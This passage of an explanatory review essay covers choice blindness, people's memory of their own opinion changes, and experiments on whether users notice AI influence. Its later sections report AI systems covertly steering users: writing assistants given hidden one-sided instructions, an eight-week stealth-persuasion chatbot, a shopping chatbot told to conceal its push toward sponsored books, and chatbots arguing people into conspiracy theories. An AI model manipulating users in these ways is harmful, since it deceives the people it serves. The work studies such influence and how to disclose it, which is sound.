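The researchers asked people why they had kept quiet. Of the ten who never objected, nine had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted inventing reasons for them. Most of those who objected only some of the time said they suspected they had pressed the wrong key. This fits their later behavior, since they objected more often as the number of swaps grew.

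On average, pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person objected, with no detectable difference between the two cases. But pupil size was a poor guide to any single trial. Using it alone, the researchers could tell swapped from ordinary trials 65.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as the original study had, with 23 people and again eight swaps each. Participants objected to 59.8% of the swaps at the time and reported 71.7% either then or afterwards. This smaller increase might mean that people missed more of the face swaps, or that they forgot more of the ones they had noticed.

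A rough calculation can help separate these possibilities. With faces, participants later identified only 52.7% of the swaps they had already objected to aloud, so their memories were poor. They also wrongly picked out 8.7% of the ordinary pairs. Of the swaps they had not objected to, they identified 29.4%. Suppose that people remember a swap they noticed silently as well as one they reported, and pick out a swap they missed only as often as an ordinary pair. If s is the share of unreported swaps that people had noticed, then:

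0.527s + 0.087(1 − s) = 0.294

This gives s ≈ 0.47, so people had noticed about half of the face swaps they didn't report. The same calculation for the photographs gives 0.96.

The second figure is probably too high, because people can work out afterwards that a swap happened. Suppose a participant remembers explaining why she liked a photograph of a lighthouse. When she sees the pair again, she much prefers the harbor, so she concludes that someone must have switched the photographs. The small number of wrong guesses about ordinary pairs doesn't rule this out, because in those pairs she prefers the photograph she remembers giving reasons for. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such hindsight may have affected the answers.

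However, hindsight can't explain everything. Before revealing anything, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps. With faces, 11 of the 20 who answered mentioned them. These answers show that those participants had noticed swaps, but not how many.

The experiments also made the swaps unusually easy to notice. Eight swaps in 30 trials give people many chances to become suspicious, and five seconds is a long time to look at a picture. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap. Although 31 later identified it, by then they had seen seven more and heard the explanation. The samples were also small. In the first experiment, only 16 of the swaps that people neither reported nor later identified had usable pupil measurements, too few to show whether pupils widen when someone really misses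 a swap.

### What the pupils can and can't settle

In 2013, the Swedish researcher Johansson and colleagues argued against the idea that people notice a swap but say nothing. They said that people who reported no swap talked about swapped choices just as they talked about real ones, and did not score higher on tests of compliance. They also cited unpublished data in which people's pupils widened only when they detected a swap.

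That last argument has not held up well. According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 paper from the same group found that people's pupils also widened when they didn't report a swap, though less than when they did. The group interpreted this as mental effort without awareness, but Grassi and colleagues think many of these people had noticed the swap.

Pupil size can't be used to tell which of these interpretations is right, because pupils may respond to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of. In the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, pupils also widened on swaps that people neither reported nor identified afterwards. People may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded without their being aware of the swap. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't report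 the alteration. The main evidence for covert detection is therefore what people said and remembered, with pupil size as supporting evidence.

If many people noticed the swaps, some of the later preference changes may have been conscious, even though the swaps caused them. Some of the people who kept quiet may have looked at the other option, decided that it was fine, and changed their minds. Several participants told Grassi and colleagues that the two pictures had been so similar that they had picked one more or less at random.

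### A failure to notice or a failure to speak up

Detection rates vary too much between experiments for there to be a single rate of choice blindness.

| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Swaps per person | Reported at once | Reported at once or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Faces on cards | 3 | 13% | Up to 26% |
| Johansson and colleagues, 2013 | Faces on cards | 3 | 11% | 33% |
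| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral statements on paper | 2 | 41.3% | 47.2% |
| Sauerland and colleagues, adolescents | Chairs on a screen | 1 | About 10% | Over half |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Photographs on a screen | 8 | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | 8 | 59.8% | 71.7% |

With distinctive photographs on a computer, most of the swaps that people seemed to miss were ones they had noticed but not reported. With unfamiliar faces, people probably missed some swaps and noticed others without reporting them. The original card trick is harder to judge because the researchers asked people to pick out the swapped faces only if they had already said they noticed something, whereas Grassi and colleagues asked everyone. Some of the people who said they had noticed nothing might have identified swaps if asked.

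A card trick also differs from a computer program. Accusing the person across the table of cheating is awkward, which would encourage people to stay silent about a swap. But a card that seems to come straight from under someone's own finger is good evidence that they chose it, so a sensible person might come to doubt their memory. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to such tricks. They expect covert detection to occur there too, which is plausible, but nobody knows how much of the 87% it explains.

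Some people may fail to notice a swap because they never compare the outcome with their choice. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), researchers asked people to rate how sympathetic faces looked, then altered some ratings by three points out of ten. Participants detected 40.5% of the changes. The researchers then told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals. Participants gave the false rating in only 2.7% of cases and came within a point of the real one in 84.5%. Those who had missed a change did not do clearly worse than those who had detected one. Participants may have rated the faces again rather than remembered their ratings, but either way most of them could have recognized the false rating if something had prompted them to check.

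Whether people miss a swap or notice it and say nothing matters less to anyone who relies on their reports than it does to psychologists, because neither group complains. It does matter for the remedy, because asking directly whether something is wrong may be enough to get someone who noticed to speak, but it won't help someone who has no memory of a different choice. Researchers have since tried swapping the choices of people who rate AI systems' answers.

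A swap is also much more noticeable than most steering by an AI system, because it replaces the whole outcome at once, seconds after the person chose, and the result contradicts what they just did. People seem to rely on that mismatch between action and result even when it misleads them. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through the wrong movement.

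The experiments by Grassi and colleagues suggest that Nora would probably notice if she ordered the biography and the shop sent the novel. But if a chatbot persuades her, over ten answers, to choose the biography, she orders it and receives the book she chose.

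## Do people notice that their own opinion has changed?

Nora can notice that a chatbot has talked her into preferring the biography only if she remembers that she used to prefer the novel. Psychologists have tested this kind of memory by recording people's opinions, changing those opinions, and then asking people what they used to think.

### Remembering an opinion that has changed

Nisbett and Wilson describe two early experiments. In the first, from 1970, Bem and McConnell had people write essays arguing against their own views. People who think they freely chose to write such an essay tend to move toward the view they argued for, and these participants did. When Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants reported their new opinion. People in a control group recalled their old opinions without difficulty.

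In the second, from 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues. One was busing, which meant sending children to schools outside their neighborhoods to make the schools racially mixed. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three, joined by a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and had well-prepared arguments for the other side. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it came to oppose it.

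Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning them that the researchers still had the first questionnaire and would check. On average, the students who had supported busing remembered opposing it. They remembered stronger opposition than the students who really had opposed it. A control group recalled their opinions accurately, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the errors. No student said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

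Later researchers objected that Bem and McConnell asked people for their current opinion first, which may have pressured them to give a matching answer about the past. These researchers produced data consistent with that explanation. The objection is reasonable, but in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) mention a follow-up study in which they varied the order and found that it made no difference to either answer.

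In two experiments, with 128 and 117 students, the researchers studied beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Students rated this from 1 to 9 at the start of a semester, and only those with clear views, meaning a rating of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, were invited to take part. About two months later, they read a text of roughly 1,900 words that used scientific research to argue for one side. They rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to circle their original rating.

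In the table, 1 means a student fully held their original view, whichever side that was, and 5 means they were unsure.

| | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, text disagreed with the student | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, text agreed | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
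| Second experiment, text agreed | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read a text they disagreed with moved 1.79 points toward the other side, but the difference between their current rating and the one they recalled was only 0.44. On this reckoning they noticed a quarter of the change. That is a little unfair to them, because the researchers had picked students with strong initial ratings, some of whom would have given a milder rating the second time whatever they read. The students who read a text they agreed with also became milder, and also remembered having been milder. Subtracting their figures gives a better estimate of what the opposing text did:

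change in belief: (4.02 − 2.23) − (2.48 − 2.06) = 1.37

change in remembered belief: (3.58 − 2.23) − (2.48 − 2.06) = 0.93

Students' memories of their old belief moved about two-thirds as far as the belief itself. The proportion was nearly the same in the second experiment, where the memories moved by 0.88 and the beliefs by 1.42.

Reading closely did not seem to help students remember their earlier belief. Wolfe and Williams tested how well students recognized sentences from the text and, in the second experiment, how much of its evidence they could list. Neither score predicted how accurately they remembered that belief.

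Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the arguments a person has just read come to mind easily, and may keep them from recalling what they based their earlier answer on. Students probably knew little about research on spanking at the start of the semester, and some may have made up their minds only when the questionnaire asked. The other explanation comes from the psychologist Michael Ross, who proposed in 1989 that people work out their past opinions by starting from the present one and asking whether it is the kind of thing that changes. Most people assume their opinions are stable, so they conclude they have always thought what they think now.

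Ross's theory implies that people who expect to have changed should overestimate how much they have changed. Some evidence supports this, since people tend to exaggerate how much their personalities have improved over time.

### Asking directly whether something changed a person's mind

To measure opinion change, pollsters usually ask people whether some event made them more or less supportive of a politician or policy, rather than asking them to recall an old opinion. Graham and Coppock (2021) call this the change format in *Asking About Attitude Change*. They found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018 alone.

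Several women accused Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Alabama, of sexual misconduct toward them when they were underage. When a poll asked voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support Moore, 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock think these voters probably meant that they supported him anyway, though some commentators took the result as a sign of depravity. They use the term "response substitution" for cases where people answer a question they would like to answer instead of the one the researcher asked.

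Suppose Nora rates her support for a higher fuel tax at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. She discusses the tax with a chatbot for ten minutes and is still at 6, as she would have been without the conversation. A survey then asks whether the conversation made her more supportive, less supportive, or neither. Nora wants to express her support for the tax, so she picks "more supportive" because that answer sounds the most favorable. The survey records an increase even though her opinion hasn't changed. If opponents of the tax answer "less supportive" for the same reason, the chatbot will appear to have driven the two sides apart without having changed anyone's mind.

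Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by letting a random part of their sample state how much they supported a person or policy before answering the change question. If people use the change question to express support, those who have already expressed it should report less change. Across nine topics, the share reporting any change was 10 percentage points lower in this group. According to *Errata*, their later corrections, the difference was 13.5 points among Democrats and 7.9 among Republicans, but only 2.2 among independents, who may have had less of an opinion to express.

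People could report a large change in their opinion even when the real change was close to zero. After reading a list of what was in the Republican tax law of 2017, 70% of Republicans said it made them more supportive of the law. Among those who stated how much they supported the law before being asked about the change, 30% said so. These groups had only 37 and 47 people. But when Graham and Coppock randomly chose who would see the list and compared support between people who saw it and people who didn't, they found no clear effect on either party.

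### Asking what a person would have thought otherwise

Graham and Coppock recommend the counterfactual format instead. Respondents rate their current support for a policy, then answer the same question again while imagining that they had not learned some piece of information. The difference between the two answers is their own estimate of the information's effect. Nora would rate the fuel tax 6, then 6 again when imagining that she had never had the conversation, and the survey would correctly record no change.

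The format helps partly because people can express their opinion before anyone asks whether it has changed. It also breaks up a hard task. To answer a question about change properly, Nora has to work out what she thinks and what she would have thought, and compare the two, all at once.

Graham and Coppock needed to know the real effects to check both formats, so they mostly used information that few people would have seen. In one case, participants read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota. A randomly chosen group also read that a Democratic colleague had accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied.

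| | Said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish | Estimated effect from the counterfactual format | Effect in the randomized experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| Republicans | 24% | −1.07 | −2.01 |

Answers to the change question suggested that the accusation hurt Cornish among Democrats and made little difference to Republicans, 57% of whom said that it had no effect on them. In the experiment, however, Republicans' support fell by two points on a seven-point scale, while Democrats' support did not measurably change, perhaps because they would not have voted for him anyway. The counterfactual format correctly showed a larger effect among Republicans than among Democrats, though Democrats still overstated their change and Republicans reported only about half of theirs.

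Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, using ten pieces of information and looking at each party separately. In 12 of them, the average answer to the change question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment. Random guessing would be wrong in about 10, so the change question was no better than chance at showing which way opinion had moved. Some of the effects in the experiment were so small that their direction was uncertain, so the 12 errors are weaker evidence against the change question than they seem.

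The counterfactual format gave estimates in the wrong direction in 3 of the 20 comparisons. The original article said that all three estimates were indistinguishable from zero, but *Errata* corrects this to two. The exception is Cornish's Democrats, who on average estimated a change of −0.49, which clearly differs from zero, although the experiment detected no effect.

Even with the better format, people's estimates differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore describe the format as a measure of what people believe about an effect, not of the effect itself.

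The counterfactual format would probably also do worse outside an experiment. The control group gave their opinion before learning the information, then learned it and answered again. Only the other group had to imagine not knowing something they already knew, and the format's estimate averages the two groups. After a real conversation with a chatbot, everyone has to imagine not knowing what they have learned. If the conversation moved Nora from 4 to 6 and she believes she was always at 6, the format will record no change, because it relies on her to reconstruct her earlier opinion, as the students did when they misremembered their views on busing.

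Graham and Coppock asked 4,034 Americans how much they supported impeaching Donald Trump, and how much they would have supported it if they hadn't already known about the revelations concerning Trump and Ukraine. About 72% gave the same answer to both questions, and the average effect was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. This is more believable than the large shifts people tend to report when asked directly how their opinions changed, but there was no record of what these people would have said without the revelations.

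### The conviction of Donald Trump

In May 2024, a New York jury convicted Trump of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. The verdict gave political scientists an unusual chance to compare what people said about whether their opinions had changed with the opinions they gave before and after it. The researchers had a panel of about 6,000 Americans whom a survey company interviewed every four weeks, and the verdict came during a round of interviews, after about 38% had answered.

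Among people who had supported Trump in the previous round, those interviewed after the verdict were 1.5 percentage points more likely to still support him than those interviewed before it. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Yet when asked directly, 60.5% of Trump's supporters said the verdict had made them much more likely to vote for him, and only 2.2% said it had made them less likely.

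As expected, almost all of the 60.5% still planned to vote for Trump. So did 92% of those who said the verdict had made them somewhat less likely to vote for him and 90% of those who said somewhat more likely, the opposite of the order their answers would suggest. Most of the answers seem to have reflected how firmly people already supported him.

The panel can't show that all of these supporters were wrong about their own feelings. A person who already plans to vote for a candidate can become more determined to do it, and a question about voting intentions doesn't measure that. Support among them was also about 94% just before the verdict, so it had little room to rise. But a campaign that took their answers as evidence of new votes would have been badly misled.

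The counterfactual format also did poorly. Before the verdict, the researchers had asked people how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and if it acquitted him. About 10% of his supporters said they would vote for him only after an acquittal. Support in this group had dropped by the next round, even among those interviewed before the verdict, who were 29 points less likely than his other supporters to still back him. The gap did not grow after the conviction. The question had identified people whose support was weak and who attributed that weakness to the trial.

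This was a harder test than Graham and Coppock's, because people had to predict their reaction to a future event instead of judging the effect of something they had just read. The two comparisons also measure slightly different things. A supporter who expected a conviction might have taken it into account weeks earlier, so the verdict itself would change little. But the researchers also found no drop among supporters who had not expected a conviction.

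### Errors in both directions

In all of these studies, people's current opinion affected what they said about how it had changed, but the resulting error depended on the question. When researchers asked what they used to think, people who had changed their minds gave an answer close to their new view, so their answers left out much of the change. Many people who were asked whether something had changed their minds responded by expressing a view they already held, so their answers indicated a change that had not happened.

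The second error also occurs outside polls about politicians. Wolfe and Williams point to research on attitude polarization, the idea that people's views become more extreme after they read arguments on both sides of an issue. Studies often find this effect when they ask people whether their views have become more extreme, but mostly don't when they compare ratings from before and after the reading.

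A researcher therefore can't correct such reports by assuming that people always understate or always overstate their changes. Recording opinions before a conversation at least removes the need to rely on memory. Without that record, if Nora says the chatbot made her more supportive of the fuel tax, it may have moved her from 4 to 6, or she may have been at 6 all along. Both are also possible if she says it made no difference.

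## Do people notice when an AI system changes their opinion?

The students who misremembered their views on busing and spanking at least knew they had heard or read an argument. A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence their opinions without appearing to argue for anything, so its influence should be harder to notice.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on a mock discussion site about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever they paused, it suggested in grey text how the post might continue, and they could accept the suggestion one word at a time. For one group, the model had hidden instructions to argue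 that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

People who wrote with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those who wrote with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some people probably accepted suggestions to save effort, since the effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was still substantial among those who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

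Participants' opinions also shifted, though less than the views expressed in the posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. The views expressed in the posts had shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations.

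The researchers then asked the people who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" and whether it had "inspired or changed" their "thinking and argument".

| | Assistant shared the person's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Agreed that the assistant inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | About 20% |

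The first row is fairly good evidence that people missed the steering. Even when the assistant opposed their view, more than half agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. The statement is flawed, though, because a suggestion can be both one-sided and reasonable. The assistant was also less one-sided for some people than for others. Independent raters judged that 86% of the sentences it wrote in full supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the sentences it completed after the writer had begun them.

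The second row is harder to interpret. The favorable assistant could have raised the share of people calling social media good from 35% to 45% by changing the answers of only one user in ten. Between a fifth and a third of users said that an assistant had influenced them, so many of those who denied it may have been right. But if the assistant moved almost everyone slightly, most of the denials were wrong. We can't tell which happened by comparing groups.

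One result suggests that people lost track of their earlier opinions. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' real earlier opinions should have been about the same. The assistant therefore seems to have changed what people remembered thinking, as the text on spanking did in the experiments by Wolfe and Williams.

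### Warnings that did not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) used the same method on more contested questions in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If someone began with "In my view", the assistant might continue that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

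Afterwards, participants rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those who had not. Roughly three-quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a majority saw no influence on their own views. The shift was larger than in the first experiment, but it still doesn't show that most of the people who saw no influence were mistaken, because a minority of users could account for it. If everyone who changed had moved by two points, fewer than a quarter of users would have changed.

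Writing a post with the assistant's suggestions also influenced participants more than reading the suggestions as static text influenced others. This may be because people come to believe what they have written, as Bem and McConnell's participants did after writing essays against their own views.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accept none probably start further from its position than the average user. This would make the assistant's effect on them look smaller than it was.

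Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

A likely reason is that a warning tells people about an assistant's bias but not how it affects them. If Nora knows that an assistant leans against fuel tax, she still has to work out what she would have written, and then thought, without the assistant. A warning afterwards is even harder to use, because by then her post mixes her own ideas with the assistant's.

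### How the influence gets past the writer

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a similar biased assistant. The interviewer replayed each person's session, showing the text and every suggestion as they appeared, and could pause to ask questions. These are good conditions for self-knowledge by Newell and Shanks's criteria, because the questions came promptly and people could see what they were describing. The researchers did not reveal the assistant's bias until after the interview.

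The writers still did not notice the assistant's influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the final text.

Bhat and colleagues think the assistant changed people's writing process. Writers normally begin by searching their memories for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion appeared after the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking. The writer then judged the suggestion, mostly by whether they agreed with it, and developed the ideas they accepted.

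Suppose Nora is writing a post about fuel tax, and without her AI assistant she would have written about air pollution. She types "The problem with fuel tax is" and stops to think. The assistant suggests "that it hits people in rural areas hardest". Nora agrees, since her aunt lives in a village with no buses, and she writes three sentences about her aunt. All of them are true and she wrote them herself. If someone asks whether the assistant influenced her post, she will remember checking its suggestion and finding it correct, but she can't remember the paragraph about air pollution that she would have written without it.

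Records of 1,291 writing sessions fit this account. When the assistant suggested something on a topic, people were much more likely to cover that topic in their finished posts, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. This may explain why people who accept no suggestions can still shift their opinions, since they have to read a suggestion to reject it.

By asking whether she agrees with a suggestion, Nora can reject claims she thinks are false, but she has little protection against a biased selection of claims she thinks are true. Nineteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that showing people a record of what happened isn't enough to make them see the influence.

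### Picking up an AI system's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a task with correct answers, which opinions about social media lack. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers had trained an AI system on the answers of earlier participants, who had a slight tendency to answer "sad". The system exaggerated this tendency and called about 65% of the sets sad.

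Each participant first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For the next 300, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. In another experiment, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer switched 4% of the time.

People presumably knew when they switched their answers after seeing the AI's. But their first answers, given before they saw what the AI had said about the same faces, also drifted toward the AI's. The share of "sad" first answers rose from 50.7% at the start of this stage to 61.4% by the end. By then, participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from their original rate to the AI's. A group that saw other people's answers, which were less biased than the AI's, did not drift.

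In a series of experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. They think this lack of awareness made people more susceptible. They measured the influence itself better than the writing experiments did, because they recorded each person's judgments beforehand instead of relying on a comparison between groups.

Awareness is harder to measure in such a task. Someone who remembers overruling the AI two times out of three can reasonably say that it had little influence on her. That would be a fair description of her deliberate decisions, but it would leave out the slow change in her first answers. Questions about influence need to distinguish between deliberate decisions and first answers, which a general question about how much the AI affected someone's answers does not do. Even if people are poorly aware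 of a drift in their half-second impressions, they might be more aware of a change in an opinion they had thought about.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The task in the first writing experiment took about six minutes on average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion over a longer period and in more ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

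Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users.

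This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a chatbot can change a population's opinions without people noticing, partly because people used the chatbot for their own purposes, which survey experiments rarely allow. The result is weaker evidence about users who often discuss politics with a chatbot, because the average includes everyone who seldom or never raised the subject. If only a tenth of the users had discussed the policy, for example, a shift of 0.34 among them alone would have produced the same average of 0.034. Kalla's average is the right figure for judging the effect on the electorate, but it could greatly understate the effect on someone who asks a chatbot about economic policy every day.

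We also can't tell from the shift in attitudes whether users noticed what the chatbot was doing. They may have realized that it kept taking the other side and discounted what it said, which would be evidence that people can detect steering. Or the subject may have come up so rarely that there was little to notice.

### Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them

A chatbot can change people's beliefs even when they know beforehand that it will try to. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it, and rated it again. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, in which people did not know the chatbot's aim, and by 9.1 points when they were told beforehand that the AI would try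 to change their minds. The difference between the two was not detectable. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not weaken the effect either.

Only 132 people received the announcement, so the experiment could detect only large differences. The estimate is compatible with anything from an effect 6.1 points smaller than in the standard version to one 2.5 points larger. The announcement might therefore have removed up to about half of the effect, but probably not most of it.

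Evidence did matter. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Participants whose belief had fallen also wrote a sentence or two about what had persuaded them, and those whose belief fell more tended to mention facts and logic. So people seem to have been roughly right about why they changed their minds. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is weak evidence of self-awareness, because an outsider would probably have guessed the same reason.

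A person can know that someone is trying to persuade her and still find the argument convincing, which is reasonable if the argument is good but less reassuring if it is false. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots could argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. People who were argued into a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot as more informative than people who were argued out of one did.

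Other experiments have found that disclosure does protect people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure reduced persuasion on British policy issues, which the researchers had chosen because AI had previously been especially persuasive on them. Before the conversation, participants saw a card that stated the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions word for word. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a general warning before a chat. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports the largest effect, from an interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

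| Experiment | What people learned | What the AI was doing | Effect of telling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | That the assistant would be, or had been, biased | Suggesting one-sided text | No reduction in the shift |
| *Just the Facts* | That the AI would try to change their minds | Arguing against a conspiracy theory, with evidence | A shift of 9.1 points instead of 10.9, which could be chance |
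| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | The chatbot's aim and exact instructions | Arguing for a policy | A smaller shift |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Which manipulative tactics the chatbot was using, as it used them | Manipulating people toward a belief | A shift of 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |

These experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show which kind of disclosure works best. The results are consistent with the idea that people can use specific information better than a general warning, especially if they get it while reading the message. The AI's behavior probably matters too. People who learn that a chatbot is using a manipulative tactic have a reason to discount what it says, but learning that a chatbot is meant to change their minds gives them no reason to reject a fact they can check. A writing assistant could provide a comparable disclosure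 by marking each one-sided suggestion as it appears.

In the experiment on manipulative tactics, the disclosures made no difference to how confident people were in their beliefs after the conversation. People whom the chatbot had moved by 15 points were about as confident as those who had seen the disclosures and barely moved. Nora therefore can't take her confidence in an opinion as a sign that nobody manipulated her into it.

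### Unnoticed influence and large influence

Six minutes with a writing assistant had an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks with a covert chatbot. The main reason is probably the difference in exposure. Everyone with a writing assistant was writing about the topic that the researchers later asked about, and most of the suggestions favored one side. Kalla's participants saw the chatbot's arguments only when a conversation happened to turn to one economic policy.

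Taking an active part may also strengthen the effect, but not enough to explain a gap of this size. In the British experiments that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes, a conversation with an AI shifted political opinions by 41% or 52% more than a 200-word message, depending on the model, so the message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect.

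Some of the difference may come from when researchers measured opinions. The writing experiments measured them within minutes. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Arguments from the first weeks of Kalla's experiment would have had time to fade, whereas the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. But even 40% of the open conversation's effect would be 0.14, about four times the effect of the covert chatbot.

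Whether people notice an influence is a poor guide to how strong it is. In these experiments, the largest effect on political attitudes came from an openly persuasive conversation with an AI. Participants presumably knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, though they may not have known how much it had changed their views. The writing assistants had smaller effects, and most users did not notice that the assistants were one-sided.

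A small effect may also leave most people with no change to report. A shift of one percentage point on a question with two answers can mean that one user in a hundred changed sides. The other 99 would be right to say that the chatbot did not change their answer. Among ten million users, the same shift would change 100,000 answers. Naaman told Science News that changing the outcome of an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania.

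## Do people notice when an AI system steers what they choose or buy?

Researchers who study political persuasion mostly rely on what people say they think, but those who study shopping can record what people choose. By promoting products at random, they can also estimate how many choices the promotion changed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with 2,012 American e-book readers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), and asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything.

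### Choosing an e-book

Participants browsed a catalog of 5,495 books and picked one, which they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others described what they wanted to a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026 and showed the five closest matches. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books suited people's requests as well as the others.

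The search page listed sponsored books at the top. One version of the chatbot also listed the sponsored book first but used the ordinary catalog descriptions. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. With one of these, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label next to each promoted book. Another had instructions to keep people from noticing the persuasion.

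| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Books they named that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

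People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing the sponsored book first made little difference. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 34 percentage points higher when the chatbot tried to persuade them than when it only listed the book first. The five models did not differ detectably.

### Noticing bias and naming the book

After choosing, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then marked the books that the system had seemed to favor. The detection score is the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scores zero, even if they could have picked out the sponsored book when asked.

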